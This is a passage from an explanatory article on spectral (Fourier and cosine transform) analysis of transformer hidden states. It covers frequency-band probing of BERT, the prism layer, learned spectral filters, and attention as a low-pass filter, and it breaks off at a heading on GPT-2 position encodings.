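# Fourier, cosine and wavelet analysis of language model hidden states

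## What is the spectrum of a language model's hidden states?

A language model is a neural network that predicts text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network represents each token as a vector, a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers. Each layer revises this vector, and the version at a given layer is the token's hidden state at that layer. At any one layer, each number in the vector rises and falls from the first token of a text to the last, much as air pressure at a microphone does over time. The spectrum of the hidden states shows how much of this variation occurs at each speed, from slow drift across the whole text to rapid change from one token to the next.

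Researchers are interested in the spectrum for interpretability, the effort to find out what a model has learned and why it behaves as it does. Developers specify how a model learns but not what it learns (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*), and knowledge of the internals has lagged behind what models can do. A spectrum can help because language has structure at different lengths. Part of speech changes from word to word, while a topic can last for pages. In *Language Through a Prism*, Tamkin, Jurafsky and Goodman (2020) proposed using rates of change to separate these levels without first deciding what counts as a clause or a sentence. A number in the hidden state that changes only once in several hundred tokens cannot be recording part of speech, though it might be recording the topic. A spectrum may therefore show what a model tracks and over what span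 of text. Finding out whether the model uses this variation requires an intervention on the model.

### From a text to a matrix

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer first replaces each token by an ID number and looks up an embedding for it, a starting vector of $d$ numbers. In many designs it also adds information about the token's place in the text. The vectors then pass through $L$ layers, each with two parts. The first part, attention, moves information between tokens. It computes a query, a key and a value from each token's vector, compares the query of one token with the keys of the others, turns the results into weights that sum to one, and takes the average of the values under those weights. The second part, a small network known as an MLP, works on each token separately. In the notation of *Topological Steering* (2026), with LN for a step that rescales the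 vectors, layer $\ell$ does this to token $t$:

$$\tilde h_t^{(\ell)} = h_t^{(\ell)} + \mathrm{Attn}\big(\mathrm{LN}(h_{1:T}^{(\ell)})\big)_t, \qquad h_t^{(\ell+1)} = \tilde h_t^{(\ell)} + \mathrm{MLP}\big(\mathrm{LN}(\tilde h_t^{(\ell)})\big).$$

Both parts add their output to the vector, so a hidden state is the embedding plus everything the layers have added so far. This is why researchers also call it the residual stream.

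Models that write text from left to right use a causal mask, which sets the attention weights on later tokens to zero. Each token's hidden state therefore depends only on that token and earlier ones. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) includes this constraint in its definition of the model. BERT, which much of the early spectral work studied, has no causal mask, so each token's hidden state also depends on the tokens after it.

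Now take one layer and stack its hidden states, one row per token and one column per coordinate. A text of $N$ tokens gives a matrix $H$ with $N$ rows and $d$ columns. (Many authors, Barez and colleagues among them, write it the other way round.) For the base version of BERT $d$ is 768 and $N$ is at most 512. Row $n$ is everything the model holds about token $n$ at that layer. Column $j$ is a single coordinate followed through the text,

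$$x_n = H_{n,j}, \qquad n = 0, 1, \dots, N-1,$$

and this is a signal in the engineer's sense, with token position in the place of time. Tamkin and colleagues call such a column a neuron. The same division appears in *From Preimage Search To Source-Grounded Feature Inversion* (2026), where the hidden width supplies the channels and a one-dimensional Fourier transform runs over the tokens.

Single columns of $H$, though convenient, may be the wrong units to analyze. Barez and colleagues point out that individual neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts, and that researchers increasingly use other units, such as directions in the space of hidden states. The transforms below also apply to these units. For a direction $v$, the signal is $Hv$, a weighted sum of the columns. The transforms are linear, so the transform of $Hv$ is the same weighted sum of the columns' transforms. Energies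 do not add up this way, so computing a direction's power spectrum requires the combined signal.

### The discrete Fourier transform

The discrete Fourier transform (DFT) rewrites a sequence of $N$ values as a sum of $N$ waves. Ribeiro (2016), in *Discrete Fourier transform*, a set of lecture slides, defines it and its inverse as

$$X_k = \frac{1}{\sqrt N}\sum_{n=0}^{N-1} x_n\, e^{-i 2\pi k n/N}, \qquad x_n = \frac{1}{\sqrt N}\sum_{k=0}^{N-1} X_k\, e^{i 2\pi k n/N}.$$

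Here $i$ is the square root of $-1$, and $e^{i\theta}$ is shorthand for $\cos\theta + i\sin\theta$. The building block with index $k$ therefore combines a cosine and a sine that each complete $k$ cycles over the text, so one cycle takes $N/k$ tokens, which is the wave's period. The coefficient $X_k$ is a complex number whose magnitude gives the strength of that wave in the signal and whose phase gives the position of its crests. For a real signal, such as a column of $H$, the coefficients above $k = N/2$ mirror those below it and add no information.

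With this scaling the transform conserves energy, a result known as Parseval's theorem:

$$\sum_{n} x_n^2 = \sum_{k} |X_k|^2.$$

The list of values $|X_k|^2$ is the power spectrum. The theorem lets us divide a coordinate's total energy among frequencies, so a statement such as "a tenth of this coordinate's energy lies at periods above 100 tokens" has a definite meaning. Scaling conventions differ, though. MIT's *Discrete Fourier Transform (DFT)* (2026), a course handout, puts a factor of $1/N$ in the forward transform and none in the inverse, so the two sides of the energy equation differ by a factor of $N$. Raw spectral values from two papers can be compared only after checking which convention each paper uses.

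The power spectrum leaves out phase, so it doesn't show where in the sequence something happened. Suppose that a coordinate is 1 at token $n_0$ and 0 everywhere else. Its DFT is $X_k = \frac{1}{\sqrt N} e^{-i2\pi k n_0/N}$, whose magnitude is $1/\sqrt N$ at every frequency. A spike at token 5 therefore has the same flat power spectrum as a spike at token 500, and only the phases differ. Rebuilding the spike also takes every wave, while a broad shape takes far fewer. For example, Ribeiro rebuilds a pulse that is high for the first 128 of 256 samples and zero afterwards, and the nine frequencies from 0 to 8 already give a good approximation. Sines and cosines form a global basis, meaning that each one extends over the whole sequence. They suit the pulse much better than the spike, which is the reason to try wavelets, short waves that each cover only a stretch of the text.

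### The cosine transform and its periods

Tamkin and colleagues used the discrete cosine transform (DCT), a close relative of the DFT, because it turns real numbers into real numbers and often produces fewer artifacts in filtering. MIT's *Discrete Cosine Transform* (2025) traces the artifacts to the ends of the signal. A DFT in effect repeats the sequence end to end, so the last value sits next to the first. If a coordinate climbs steadily through a text, it drops abruptly at every join, which adds high frequencies that the text never contained. The DCT in effect attaches a mirror image of the sequence before repeating it, which removes the drop and leaves only an abrupt change in slope.

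The DCT comes in several types, of which type II is the usual one. In the scaling that Weisstein, in *Discrete Cosine Transform*, gives, it reads

$$C_k = \alpha_k \sum_{n=0}^{N-1} x_n \cos\!\left[\frac{\pi}{N}\left(n+\tfrac12\right)k\right], \qquad x_n = \sum_{k=0}^{N-1} \alpha_k C_k \cos\!\left[\frac{\pi}{N}\left(n+\tfrac12\right)k\right],$$

with $\alpha_0 = \sqrt{1/N}$ and $\alpha_k = \sqrt{2/N}$ for all other $k$. These factors make the transform conserve energy. Tamkin and colleagues leave them out of their formula. That does no harm to filtering, since the inverse undoes whatever scaling the forward transform had, but squares of the unscaled coefficients overstate the constant term, $k = 0$, by a factor of two against all the others.

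The DCT has a drawback too, because its coefficients have a sign but no phase. The number of coefficients it needs for a wave of a given period therefore depends on where the wave's crests fall. MIT's example is a cosine that completes one cycle in eight samples. The DFT represents it with two coefficients, while the DCT needs several, or just one if the wave is shifted by half a sample. For signals that mostly vary slowly, the DCT usually does better than the DFT because its higher coefficients shrink faster.

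To read a DCT spectrum in tokens, one needs the period of each index. From one token to the next the angle inside the cosine grows by $\pi k/N$, and a full cycle is $2\pi$, so the period is

$$P_k = \frac{2\pi}{\pi k/N} = \frac{2N}{k} \text{ tokens},$$

twice the DFT's $N/k$. For $N = 512$, index 1 has a period of 1,024 tokens and completes half a cycle over the text. Index 8 has a period of $1024/8 = 128$ tokens. The top index, 511, has a period of $1024/511$, or about 2, and nothing shorter is possible: the fastest thing a row of values can do is alternate, up, down, up, down.

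Published figures do not always agree with this. Tamkin and colleagues assign index 8 a frequency of $2 \times 8 = 16$ cycles and hence a period of 32 tokens, but their own formula gives four cycles over 512 tokens. Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and Plank (2022), in *Spectral Probing*, write that the highest wave completes a cycle at every timestep, when it takes about two. (A wave with one cycle per token would have the same value at every token and look like a constant.) The slip matters because Tamkin and colleagues name their five frequency bands after linguistic units on the strength of these periods:

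| Band | DCT indices | Unit that Tamkin and colleagues name | Period they give, in tokens | Period from $2N/k$, in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0–1 | document | 256 and up | 1,024 and up |
| Mid-low | 2–8 | paragraph | 32–256 | 128–512 |
| Mid | 9–33 | sentence | 8–32 | 31–114 |
| Mid-high | 34–129 | clause | 2–8 | 8–30 |
| High | 130–511 | word | 1–2 | 2–8 |

The filters act on the indices, so the measured results still hold. However, the token spans given for the bands need correcting. The "word" band, for example, includes waves with periods of up to nearly eight tokens.

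The period that an index represents also depends on the length of the text. Index 8 has a period of 128 tokens in a text of 512 tokens and of 32 tokens in a text of 128. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues keep one weight per frequency for the maximum length and average neighbouring weights for shorter inputs, so that each weight stays at roughly the same period. Shorter texts also have less detailed spectra, because neighbouring DFT frequencies lie $2\pi/N$ apart. Waves with periods of 25 and about 22 tokens fall on separate, adjacent frequencies only once the text has 200 tokens.

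### Filters

A spectral filter transforms a signal, changes some of its coefficients and transforms it back. A low-pass filter keeps the slow waves, a high-pass filter keeps the fast ones, and a band-pass filter keeps a range in between.

Suppose one coordinate of the hidden state takes the values 1, 1, 3, 3 over a text of four tokens. Its total energy is $1 + 1 + 9 + 9 = 20$. In the energy-conserving DCT, 16 of this is in the constant term, about 3.41 in index 1 (period 8 tokens), none in index 2, and about 0.59 in index 3 (period 2.7 tokens). A low-pass filter that keeps indices 0 and 1 gives 0.79, 1.5, 2.5, 3.21, which turns the step into a ramp. The complementary high-pass filter gives 0.21, −0.5, 0.5, −0.21, which is largest around the jump. The two outputs add up to the original values.

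Tamkin and colleagues set the unwanted coefficients to zero. They acknowledge that this "brick wall" filter can leave artifacts in the output, which a gentler cut-off would reduce, and they leave gentler filters and wavelets to future work. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues instead give each frequency a weight between 0 and 1, learned by training on a task. The learned weights show which frequencies help with the task, and these frequencies need not form one continuous band.

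In the toy case, the filter changed the first token's value from 1 to 0.79 because of the value two tokens later. Filtering generally mixes positions in this way, since every coefficient depends on every value in the sequence. BERT's hidden states already draw on the whole input, so the mixing adds no text that the model could not see. But in a left-to-right model, filtering adds traces of later text to an early token's vector, and a classifier that reads the vector can score well by using information that the model did not have at that point.

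### Other axes, and another meaning of "spectral"

The transforms described so far run along the position axis. Some studies instead fix a token and transform its hidden state along the depth axis, from layer to layer. This sequence is only as long as the model is deep, and it is a running total because each layer adds to what is already there. Running totals tend to drift slowly even when the separate additions are unrelated, so finding mostly low frequencies along depth is weak evidence that the layers' additions are related. Other studies put the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on into the same slot of a prompt, collect one hidden state for each, and transform along the value of the number. A period of 10 on that axis means that the hidden state repeats with the number's last digit, not every ten tokens of text. The transform can also be applied to attention weights, which form a matrix with one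 row and one column per token. A wave in that matrix describes how the model moves information and need not appear in the hidden states.

In much of the machine learning literature, "spectral" refers instead to the singular values of a matrix, which measure how strongly $H$ stretches vectors along its main directions. Shuffling the rows of $H$, which correspond to tokens, leaves the singular values unchanged but generally changes the Fourier spectrum of every column.

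### How position gets into the vectors

Waves along the position axis can come from the text or from the way a model marks position. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) explains that attention by itself does not account for token order, so the network needs each token's position explicitly. Designers have supplied it in several ways.

BERT and GPT-2 use learned position encodings, which are a table with one vector per position. The model adds the vector for position $n$ to the embedding of the token there, and training sets the table's entries like any other parameters. Each column of the table is a signal along the position axis. Nothing in the design makes the signal smooth or periodic, so any regular wave in it comes from training.

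The original transformer used sinusoidal position encodings, which are fixed waves. *A Deep RL based Framework for Targeted White Matter Tractography* (2026), a medical-imaging paper that uses the same architecture, restates the formula, in which coordinate $2i$ of the encoding at position $n$ is $\sin(n/10000^{2i/d})$ and coordinate $2i+1$ is the cosine of the same angle. The periods range from $2\pi$, or about 6.3 tokens, to nearly 63,000 tokens. The input to the first layer of such a model contains these waves by construction, so we learn nothing new by finding them there.

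Rotary position embedding (RoPE), common in recent models, acts inside attention and adds nothing to the embedding. It splits each query and key into pairs of coordinates and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. For a query at position $m$ and a key at position $n$, the angles for a given pair are $m\theta$ and $n\theta$, so the pair's contribution to the query-key dot product depends on position only through the difference, $(m-n)\theta$. Each pair has its own $\theta$, so RoPE too has a range of periods. But because RoPE rotates only queries and keys, it doesn't add a wave to the hidden state. If a rotary model's hidden states do show a regular wave along the position axis, it must come from the layers' computation or from the text.

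## What do slow and fast changes in hidden states encode?

Researchers usually find out what the waves along the position axis carry by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts some label from a frozen model's hidden states. If a probe can predict a word's part of speech from the fast waves alone, those waves carry information about part of speech. Tamkin and colleagues ran this experiment on BERT, and later studies reused their frequency bands and tasks.

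### Probing one band at a time

Tamkin and colleagues filtered BERT's hidden states down to one of their five bands at a time and trained a linear classifier on the result. They did this for three tasks whose labels change at different rates:

- **Part of speech.** The probe labels each word of the Penn Treebank, a hand-tagged collection of English sentences.
- **Dialogue act.** The probe says what an utterance in the Switchboard conversations does, for example apologize or hedge.
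- **Topic.** The probe says which of twenty online discussion groups a message in the 20 Newsgroups collection came from.

In all three tasks, the probe takes one token's vector at a time as input. For topic, it therefore has to predict a message's newsgroup from any single token in the message.

Among the bands, the high band gave the best accuracy for part of speech, though the unfiltered vectors gave better. The middle band was best for dialogue acts, roughly matching the unfiltered vectors, and the low band was best for topic, beating them by a wide margin. Tamkin and colleagues also trained a probe on BERT's own training task, guessing masked words. Its accuracy varied across the bands much as it did for part of speech, and they concluded that guessing masked words is largely a local task.

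Müller-Eberstein and colleagues repeated the part-of-speech and topic experiments with five random initializations each and found the same order of bands:

| Part of the spectrum kept | Part of speech, accuracy (%) | Topic, accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All (unfiltered) | 95.8 | 41.3 |
| Low | 21.9 | 71.2 |
| Mid-low | 21.8 | 18.4 |
| Mid | 26.2 | 5.6 |
| Mid-high | 48.6 | 5.6 |
| High | 90.6 | 5.6 |

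The topic column looks like strong evidence that BERT stores topic in slow waves. Much of it, however, follows from the design of the task. Write $\tilde h_n$ for the filtered vector at token $n$. A linear probe gives topic $c$ the score $w_c \cdot \tilde h_n + b_c$. Every DCT wave except the constant one sums to zero over the text, so once a filter removes the constant term,

$$\frac1N\sum_{n=0}^{N-1}\big(w_c\cdot\tilde h_n + b_c\big) = b_c.$$

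The average score for each topic is then the same for every document. The probe can raise the right topic's score at some tokens only by lowering it at others, so accuracy in three of the bands is, unsurprisingly, close to guessing among twenty groups.

The low band has the opposite advantage. It keeps indices 0 and 1, which turn each coordinate into

$$\tilde x_n = \bar x + a\cos\!\left[\frac{\pi}{N}\left(n+\tfrac12\right)\right],$$

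where $\bar x$ is the coordinate's average over the text and $a$ sets a gentle tilt from beginning to end. Every token's vector becomes almost the average vector of the document. Averaging suppresses what is peculiar to single words and keeps what the words share, and a probe that reads such a vector has in effect read the whole message. This probably also explains a discrepancy that troubled one reviewer of the paper that Tamkin and colleagues submitted to the NeurIPS conference. BERT's unfiltered vectors scored 32% on 20 Newsgroups in their experiments, while the reviewer pointed to a published system with 86.8%. A system that classifies a document normally reads all of it, and the unfiltered probe has one token.

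Another reviewer objected that the paper infers BERT's timescales from tasks whose own timescales it assumes. This is a good objection for topic, because any label that stays constant over a text will favour the low band regardless of the model. The dialogue-act result is more informative. An input of about 500 tokens of conversation contains many utterances, and the label changes several times within it, so we can't predict from the label's timescale alone which band should do best.

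The bands also differ greatly in size. Tamkin and colleagues gave each band about four times as many frequencies as the one below it, so the five bands contain 2, 7, 25, 96 and 382 of the 512 frequencies. The high band therefore keeps about three quarters of the coefficients, which may partly explain its success with part of speech. Separating the effect of band size from the effect of frequency would require bands of equal size.

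Tamkin and colleagues present their results as a separation of scales at the level of individual neurons. Their probes cannot show this. Let $F$ be the matrix that filters along the tokens and $W$ the probe's weights, so that the scores are $FHW$ plus a constant for each label. If we rotate the space of hidden states by any matrix $R$, the neurons become mixtures of the old ones, but a probe with weights $R^{-1}W$ gives exactly the same scores:

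$$F(HR)(R^{-1}W) = FHW.$$

The same filter acts on every coordinate, so rotating the coordinates would not change the result. The experiments therefore show what information is available in the hidden states as a whole at each speed of change, but not whether single neurons specialize in slow or fast change.

### What the names of the bands mean

The band names "word", "clause" and "sentence" match units of language only roughly. The periods in the preprint by Tamkin and colleagues are about four times shorter than those given by the formula $2N/k$. With the correct periods, the "sentence" band has waves of 31 to 114 tokens, which is long for a sentence. Half a period may be a better length to compare with a unit of language, because a wave stays on one side of its average for that long. A stretch of 20 tokens with a high value, for example, matches a period of about 40. By this measure,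 the high band ("word") tracks stretches of 1 to 4 tokens, the mid-high band ("clause") 4 to 15, the mid band ("sentence") 16 to 57 and the mid-low band 64 to 256. "Clause" and "sentence" then roughly fit, while the "word" band covers short phrases as well as words. The band edges come from the fourfold rule, which reflects the idea that a unit at one level consists of several units from the level below, and not from the lengths of actual clauses or sentences.

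*Interpreting Transformers using Spectral Analysis*, a student project by Jha, Mohanty and Garg that Tamkin mentored, copies the table of bands with its wrong periods and gives the period as $N/2k$, a quarter of the correct value. It then defines a finer bin for waves of "one token", which in fact holds periods from 2 to 6 tokens. It also confuses periods with positions. For a hotel review, it converts a peak at index 28 into a period of 8.8 tokens and attributes it to the eighth and ninth tokens, "exceptional room", but a period is the length of a wave's cycle and doesn't identify a position in the text.

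### The prism layer

Besides probing an unmodified BERT, Tamkin and colleagues built a version that has to represent different scales in separate coordinates. Their prism layer divides the 768 coordinates into five groups of about 153 and filters each group to keep only one frequency band. Coordinates in the low group can then change only slowly over the text, while those in the high group cannot hold a lasting value. They placed this layer after BERT's last layer and trained the whole model for another 50,000 steps to predict masked words in Wikipedia articles, so that the layers below could adapt. For comparison, they gave an ordinary BERT the same extra training.

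| Task | BERT | BERT + prism | Low group alone | High group alone | Prism after every layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | 32.2 | 51.0 | 45.1 | 5.3 | 45.2 |
| Dialogue act | 47.1 | 54.0 | – | – | 51.8 |
| Part of speech | 95.9 | 94.4 | 16.8 | 84.1 | 94.0 |

The extra training had not weakened the ordinary BERT, whose probe accuracies before that training were 28.9% on topic, 41.8% on dialogue acts and 94.6% on part of speech. Prism layers throughout the network did worse than a single one at the end, and Tamkin and colleagues suspect that removing frequencies early in the network reduces the model's capacity.

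Most of the gain on topic probably again comes from averaging, since a coordinate in the low group holds nearly the same value at every token. When Müller-Eberstein and colleagues applied a plain low-pass filter to an unmodified BERT, topic accuracy rose by 30 points, compared with 19 for the prism, although the two teams prepared the data differently. There is little reason to retrain the model for topic alone. The prism's advantage is that one vector works fairly well for all three tasks, although it loses 1.5 points on part of speech. A conference reviewer asked how these fixed filters compare with a learned way of mixing tokens. That experiment would have been useful, because the published comparison tests the prism only against BERT.

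The second test of the prism concerned long-range context. Tamkin and colleagues masked the tokens from position 200 to 300 in 1,600 inputs, so that tokens in the middle of the gap had no visible neighbours nearby. They then recorded the probability that each model gave to the correct tokens. The prism model gave the masked tokens clearly higher probability than BERT did, but it did worse than BERT on the visible tokens outside the gap, with an extra dip right next to it. Tamkin and colleagues interpreted the dip as a sign that the prism model relies on more distant text than BERT does.

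A simpler explanation for at least part of this is that the prism's filters mix positions. Through the slow groups, a masked token in the middle of the gap receives a weighted sum of the visible text on both sides, even if no attention head moves that information. The filters also mix the hundred identical masks into the vectors of the tokens beside them. The test shows that the prism model can use distant context, but not that the underlying BERT layers have learned to represent longer-range structure.

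### Learning which frequencies matter

Five fixed bands can fail to capture what a task needs when it relies on a mix of slow and fast waves, so Müller-Eberstein and colleagues learn a weight for each frequency instead. They train these weights together with a linear probe while BERT stays frozen. All 768 coordinates share the same weights, which add 512 parameters to a probe that has between 1,538 and 36,912.

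In English, the learned filter reached 95.9% on part of speech, slightly above the unfiltered vectors and more than five points above the best fixed band. It gave the most weight to fast waves but kept much of the rest of the spectrum. The part of speech of an ambiguous word can depend on the sentence around it, which helps explain why the high band did worse than the unfiltered vectors. On topic, the learned filter reached 72.1%, against 71.2% for the low band, and removed nearly everything except the slowest waves.

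Müller-Eberstein and colleagues then tested multilingual BERT on seven tasks in German, English, Spanish, French, Japanese and Chinese. In the question-answering task, the probe predicts whether a given answer is correct. In natural language inference, it predicts whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

| Task | Unfiltered (%) | Learned filter (%) | Frequencies with most weight |
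|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 92.4 | 92.5 | broad, strongest at the fast end |
| Dependency relation | 78.6 | 79.3 | mid-high |
| Named entities | 88.0 | 88.1 | broad, with more slow waves than the two above |
| Question answering | 62.9 | 67.1 | slow, with some mid-low and a little fast |
| Sentiment | 57.4 | 64.3 | slow |
| Topic | 27.1 | 37.2 | slow |
| Natural language inference | 44.1 | 56.3 | slow |

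The profiles hardly depend on language. They overlap by 94 to 98% for any two of the six languages, including English and Japanese, which differ in how their words are split into tokens and in how far apart grammatically related words are. Noise would be unlikely to produce such agreement.

It is less clear how much of the agreement comes from multilingual BERT and how much from the labels. The last four tasks in the table assign one label to a whole input, and the probe has to predict that label at every token. These tasks also have slow profiles and large gains from filtering, which would be expected if averaging over tokens helps the probe predict a constant label. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues connect the slow profiles to the success of sentence embeddings that average over tokens.

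The three tasks that label each word are better evidence, because their profiles differ even though the labels in all three change from word to word. Labeling dependency relations (how a word attaches to another, for instance as its subject or object) relies most on waves about as long as a phrase. Labeling named entities, such as people and places, relies more on slow waves. This order is plausible, since recognizing that "Washington" is a person can require more of the sentence than recognizing it as a noun.

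Only the relative sizes of the weights in a profile are informative, because halving every weight in the filter and doubling the probe's own weights leaves the predictions unchanged. Training may also leave a frequency's weight close to its starting value if that frequency has very little energy, since it then has little effect on the predictions. A weight near zero is therefore stronger evidence that a task doesn't need a frequency than a nonzero weight is that the task uses it.

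### How the spectrum changes with depth

All of these probes use BERT's last layer. In *Fourier Transformer*, He, Yang and colleagues (2023) examined how the spectrum changes across the layers of RoBERTa, which has BERT's architecture but a revised training procedure. For each layer, they took the DFT of every coordinate along the token sequence and averaged the amplitudes over all coordinates and over the validation texts of WikiText-103, the Wikipedia collection that Tamkin and colleagues trained on.

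The spectrum of the word embeddings is nearly flat, apart from several spikes at low frequencies. We would expect a flat spectrum if each value barely helped predict the next, and neighbouring words do tend to be different. In deeper layers the energy moves toward low frequencies and the spikes smooth out, though a long tail remains at high frequencies. He and colleagues conclude that neighbouring hidden states become more alike with depth, but they don't explain the spikes. RoBERTa uses learned position vectors, which are the same for every text, so averaging across texts would not remove them. If the plotted embeddings include these vectors, they are an obvious candidate for the cause of the spikes.

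Jha and colleagues report a similar trend for DistilBERT, a smaller model trained to imitate BERT. From the first layer to the last, the high band's share fell from 67% to 47%, and the low band's share rose from 5% to 19%. This evidence is thin because it comes from one 200-word review. Jha and colleagues took the high band's large share to mean that the model relies mainly on single words. But the high band contains 382 of the 512 frequencies, so its share would be about 75% even in random numbers, and the measured share is below that in every layer. The low band's share would be only 0.4% in random numbers, so it is by far the strongest band for its size.

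If hidden states in deep layers vary slowly along the sequence, dropping their high-frequency components might lose little information. He et al. built a model on this idea. Between two layers, it takes the DCT of the hidden states, drops the highest-frequency coefficients and transforms the rest back into a shorter sequence, so the remaining layers have fewer vectors to process. They also tried dropping low-frequency components, weak components and the constant term, but dropping the highest frequencies worked best.

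They tested the idea on BART, which has an encoder that reads a text and a decoder that writes one. They removed some of the frequencies after the encoder's second layer and fine-tuned the model. On news summaries from CNN and the Daily Mail, they dropped half of the frequencies. The model scored 44.65 on ROUGE-1, which counts words shared with a human summary, compared with 44.16 for ordinary BART. On ELI5, a collection of long answers to questions from Reddit, they dropped 70%. ROUGE-L, which rewards words in the same order as the reference answer, fell from 26.8 to 26.2, and a short round of further pretraining raised it to 26.9. When they varied the cut-off on ELI5, scores changed little until less than about 30% of the frequencies remained, then fell sharply.

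These cuts are milder than they sound. Keeping the slowest 30% of the DCT indices keeps every wave with a period above $2/0.3$, or about 6.7 tokens, which includes everything outside the "word" band and a little of that band. The decoder also still has access to fast variation. The first part of the encoder, before the cut, runs at full length, and He and colleagues add its output to that of the second part because the decoder needs fine-grained positions. So the BART results show that ten of the encoder's twelve layers can work on a smoothed text after fine-tuning, but not that the model can do without fast variation. Part-of-speech accuracy collapsed when Müller-Eberstein and colleagues removed the high band from BERT, which suggests that fine detail is still there in the last layer.

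He and colleagues also trained small models from scratch on the Long Range Arena, a set of five classification tasks with inputs of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. These models drop 80% of the sequence length at the first layer and average 67.5% accuracy, against 54.4% for a standard transformer. Their weakest result relative to other efficient models was on nested arithmetic expressions, where they scored 40.7% and the best of the other models scored 46.9%. He and colleagues suggest that smoothing does more damage there because a single token can change the value of an expression. Since these models were trained with the filter in place, their results show what a transformer can learn to do with smoothed input. The RoBERTa spectra are the relevant evidence for what ordinary training produces.

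### Does attention smooth the hidden states?

One proposed cause of the drift toward slow waves is attention. Let $A$ be the matrix of attention weights and $z$ the values of one hidden-state coordinate across the tokens. If we ignore the value matrices, attention replaces $z$ with $Az$. Each row of $A$ contains positive weights that sum to one, so every new value is a weighted average of the old ones. Unless the old values are all equal, each average lies strictly between the smallest and the largest of them, so the spread shrinks.

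For example, take two tokens with the weights

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}0.7&0.3\\0.4&0.6\end{pmatrix}$$

and starting values 1 and 0. One round of attention gives 0.7 and 0.4, and a second gives 0.61 and 0.52. The difference between the tokens goes from 1 to 0.3 to 0.09, while both values approach 0.571.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *Anti-Oversmoothing in Deep Vision Transformers via the Fourier Domain Analysis*, proved the general version for transformers that process images, where the tokens are patches of a picture. They split a signal into its mean over the tokens, $\mathcal{DC}[z]$, and everything else, $\mathcal{HC}[z]$, and showed that for any matrix of softmax attention weights

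$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\frac{\lVert\mathcal{HC}[A^t z]\rVert}{\lVert\mathcal{DC}[A^t z]\rVert}=0.$$

The proof uses the Perron–Frobenius theorem, which implies that a matrix of this kind has a largest eigenvalue of 1, with the constant signal as its eigenvector, and that all other eigenvalues are smaller in magnitude. Repeated multiplication by the matrix therefore leaves only the constant part of the signal. Wang and colleagues extend the result to products of different attention matrices, which is closer to a real network because each layer computes new attention weights.

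They call attention a low-pass filter on these grounds, but the term has a weaker meaning here than it did for BERT's bands. The theorem separates the mean from everything else and does not distinguish a wave with a period of 100 tokens from one with a period of 3. It would also hold if we shuffled the tokens, so it cannot by itself explain why RoBERTa's spectrum tilts gradually toward the slow end. Attention to nearby tokens could explain that tilt. A head that gives equal weight to a token and its two neighbours multiplies a wave of period $P$ by $\frac13\big(1+2\cos(2\pi/P)\big)$, which is 0.999 for a period of 100 tokens, 0.54 for a period of 5 and zero for a period of 3.

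Nor does the theorem give the speed of the smoothing. For that, Wang and colleagues derive an upper bound. If $\alpha$ is the largest attention score in absolute value before the softmax and $W_V$ is the matrix that produces the values, one attention layer multiplies the size of the non-constant part by at most

$$\lVert W_V\rVert_2\sqrt{\frac{n e^{2\alpha}}{e^{2\alpha}+n-1}}.$$

For $n = 512$ tokens and $\alpha = 1$, the square root is about 2.7, so the bound guarantees shrinkage only if $\lVert W_V\rVert_2$, the most that $W_V$ can stretch a vector, is below 0.37. Larger scores make this condition stricter. The bound is also loose, since the square root equals 1 even at $\alpha = 0$, when every token attends equally to all tokens and the non-constant part vanishes at once. The bound is therefore a poor guide to how much a trained model smooths.

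A real layer does more than multiply by $A$. Wang and colleagues show that combining several heads changes the bound only by a constant factor. The residual connection, which adds the layer's input back to its output, changes the rate in the bound from $r$ to $1 + r$. Because this is always above 1, the bound no longer guarantees that the differences between tokens shrink to zero. They argue that the differences still shrink relative to the mean. In the two-token example, $z + Az$ doubles the constant part and multiplies the difference by 1.3, so relative to the constant part the difference shrinks by a factor of 0.65 per layer instead of 0.3. *Provable Low-Frequency Bias of In-Context Learning of Representations* (2025) reaches a compatible result in a simplified model of attention, where a residual connection narrows the spectral gap, which measures how far the dominant components exceed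 the others.

An attention layer with a residual connection can act as a high-pass filter. Wang and colleagues therefore go too far when they claim that no combination of heads, residual connections and MLPs can make an attention layer more than a low-pass filter. The matrices that produce a head's output can reverse its sign, and the layer then computes $z - Az$. In the example, this removes the constant part and leaves the difference at 0.7 of its size. Upper bounds on how much the non-constant part can grow do not rule this out. Whether attention plus residual smooths a coordinate depends on what the model has learned, so it has to be measured.

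Wang and colleagues describe an MLP by the most it can stretch the difference between two inputs, which multiplies the bound by another constant. But an MLP is nonlinear, so it can create frequencies that its input lacked, and fast variation in a deep layer need not come from the embeddings. For example, squaring a cosine gives $\cos^2\theta = \frac12(1+\cos 2\theta)$, which turns a wave with a period of 20 tokens into a constant plus a wave with a period of 10 tokens. An MLP that responds only above a threshold can also turn a slow drift into a sudden step.

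The practical results so far concern images. Wang and colleagues wrote each attention matrix as a uniform average plus a remainder, $A = \frac1n\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^T + A_{HP}$, and let training amplify the remainder. Together with a similar adjustment of the hidden states, this improved several vision transformers by up to 1.1%. *Frequency-Aware Token Reduction for Efficient Vision Transformer* (2025) uses the same split. The output of $A_{HP}$ doesn't depend on the mean of its input but can have a nonzero mean of its own, so the paper's description of $A_{HP}$ as leaving only the differences between tokens is not quite right. In the two-token example, $A_{HP}$ turns the values 1 and 0 into 0.2 and −0.1, whose mean is 0.05.

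BERT, RoBERTa, DistilBERT and BART's encoder date from 2018 and 2019, and each reads a text in both directions. Their spectra may be a poor guide to models that read from left to right, because a causal mask changes the averaging. The first token can attend only to itself. If we mask the example, the weights become

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0.4&0.6\end{pmatrix},$$

and the values 1 and 0 turn into 1 and 0.4, then 1 and 0.64, and so on toward 1 and 1. Repeated attention still makes all tokens alike, but they converge on the first token's value instead of a compromise between them. The amount of smoothing also varies along the text. With equal weights, the second token averages over two values and the five-hundredth over five hundred, so the output can jump about near the beginning and barely moves near the end. A single power spectrum for the whole text would blend the two.

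## Do models store positions and numbers as waves?

The spectra in the last section mix information about a text's content with information about each token's position. The position information is easiest to study in vectors that are the same for every text, such as GPT-2's learned position encodings.

### The helix in GPT-2

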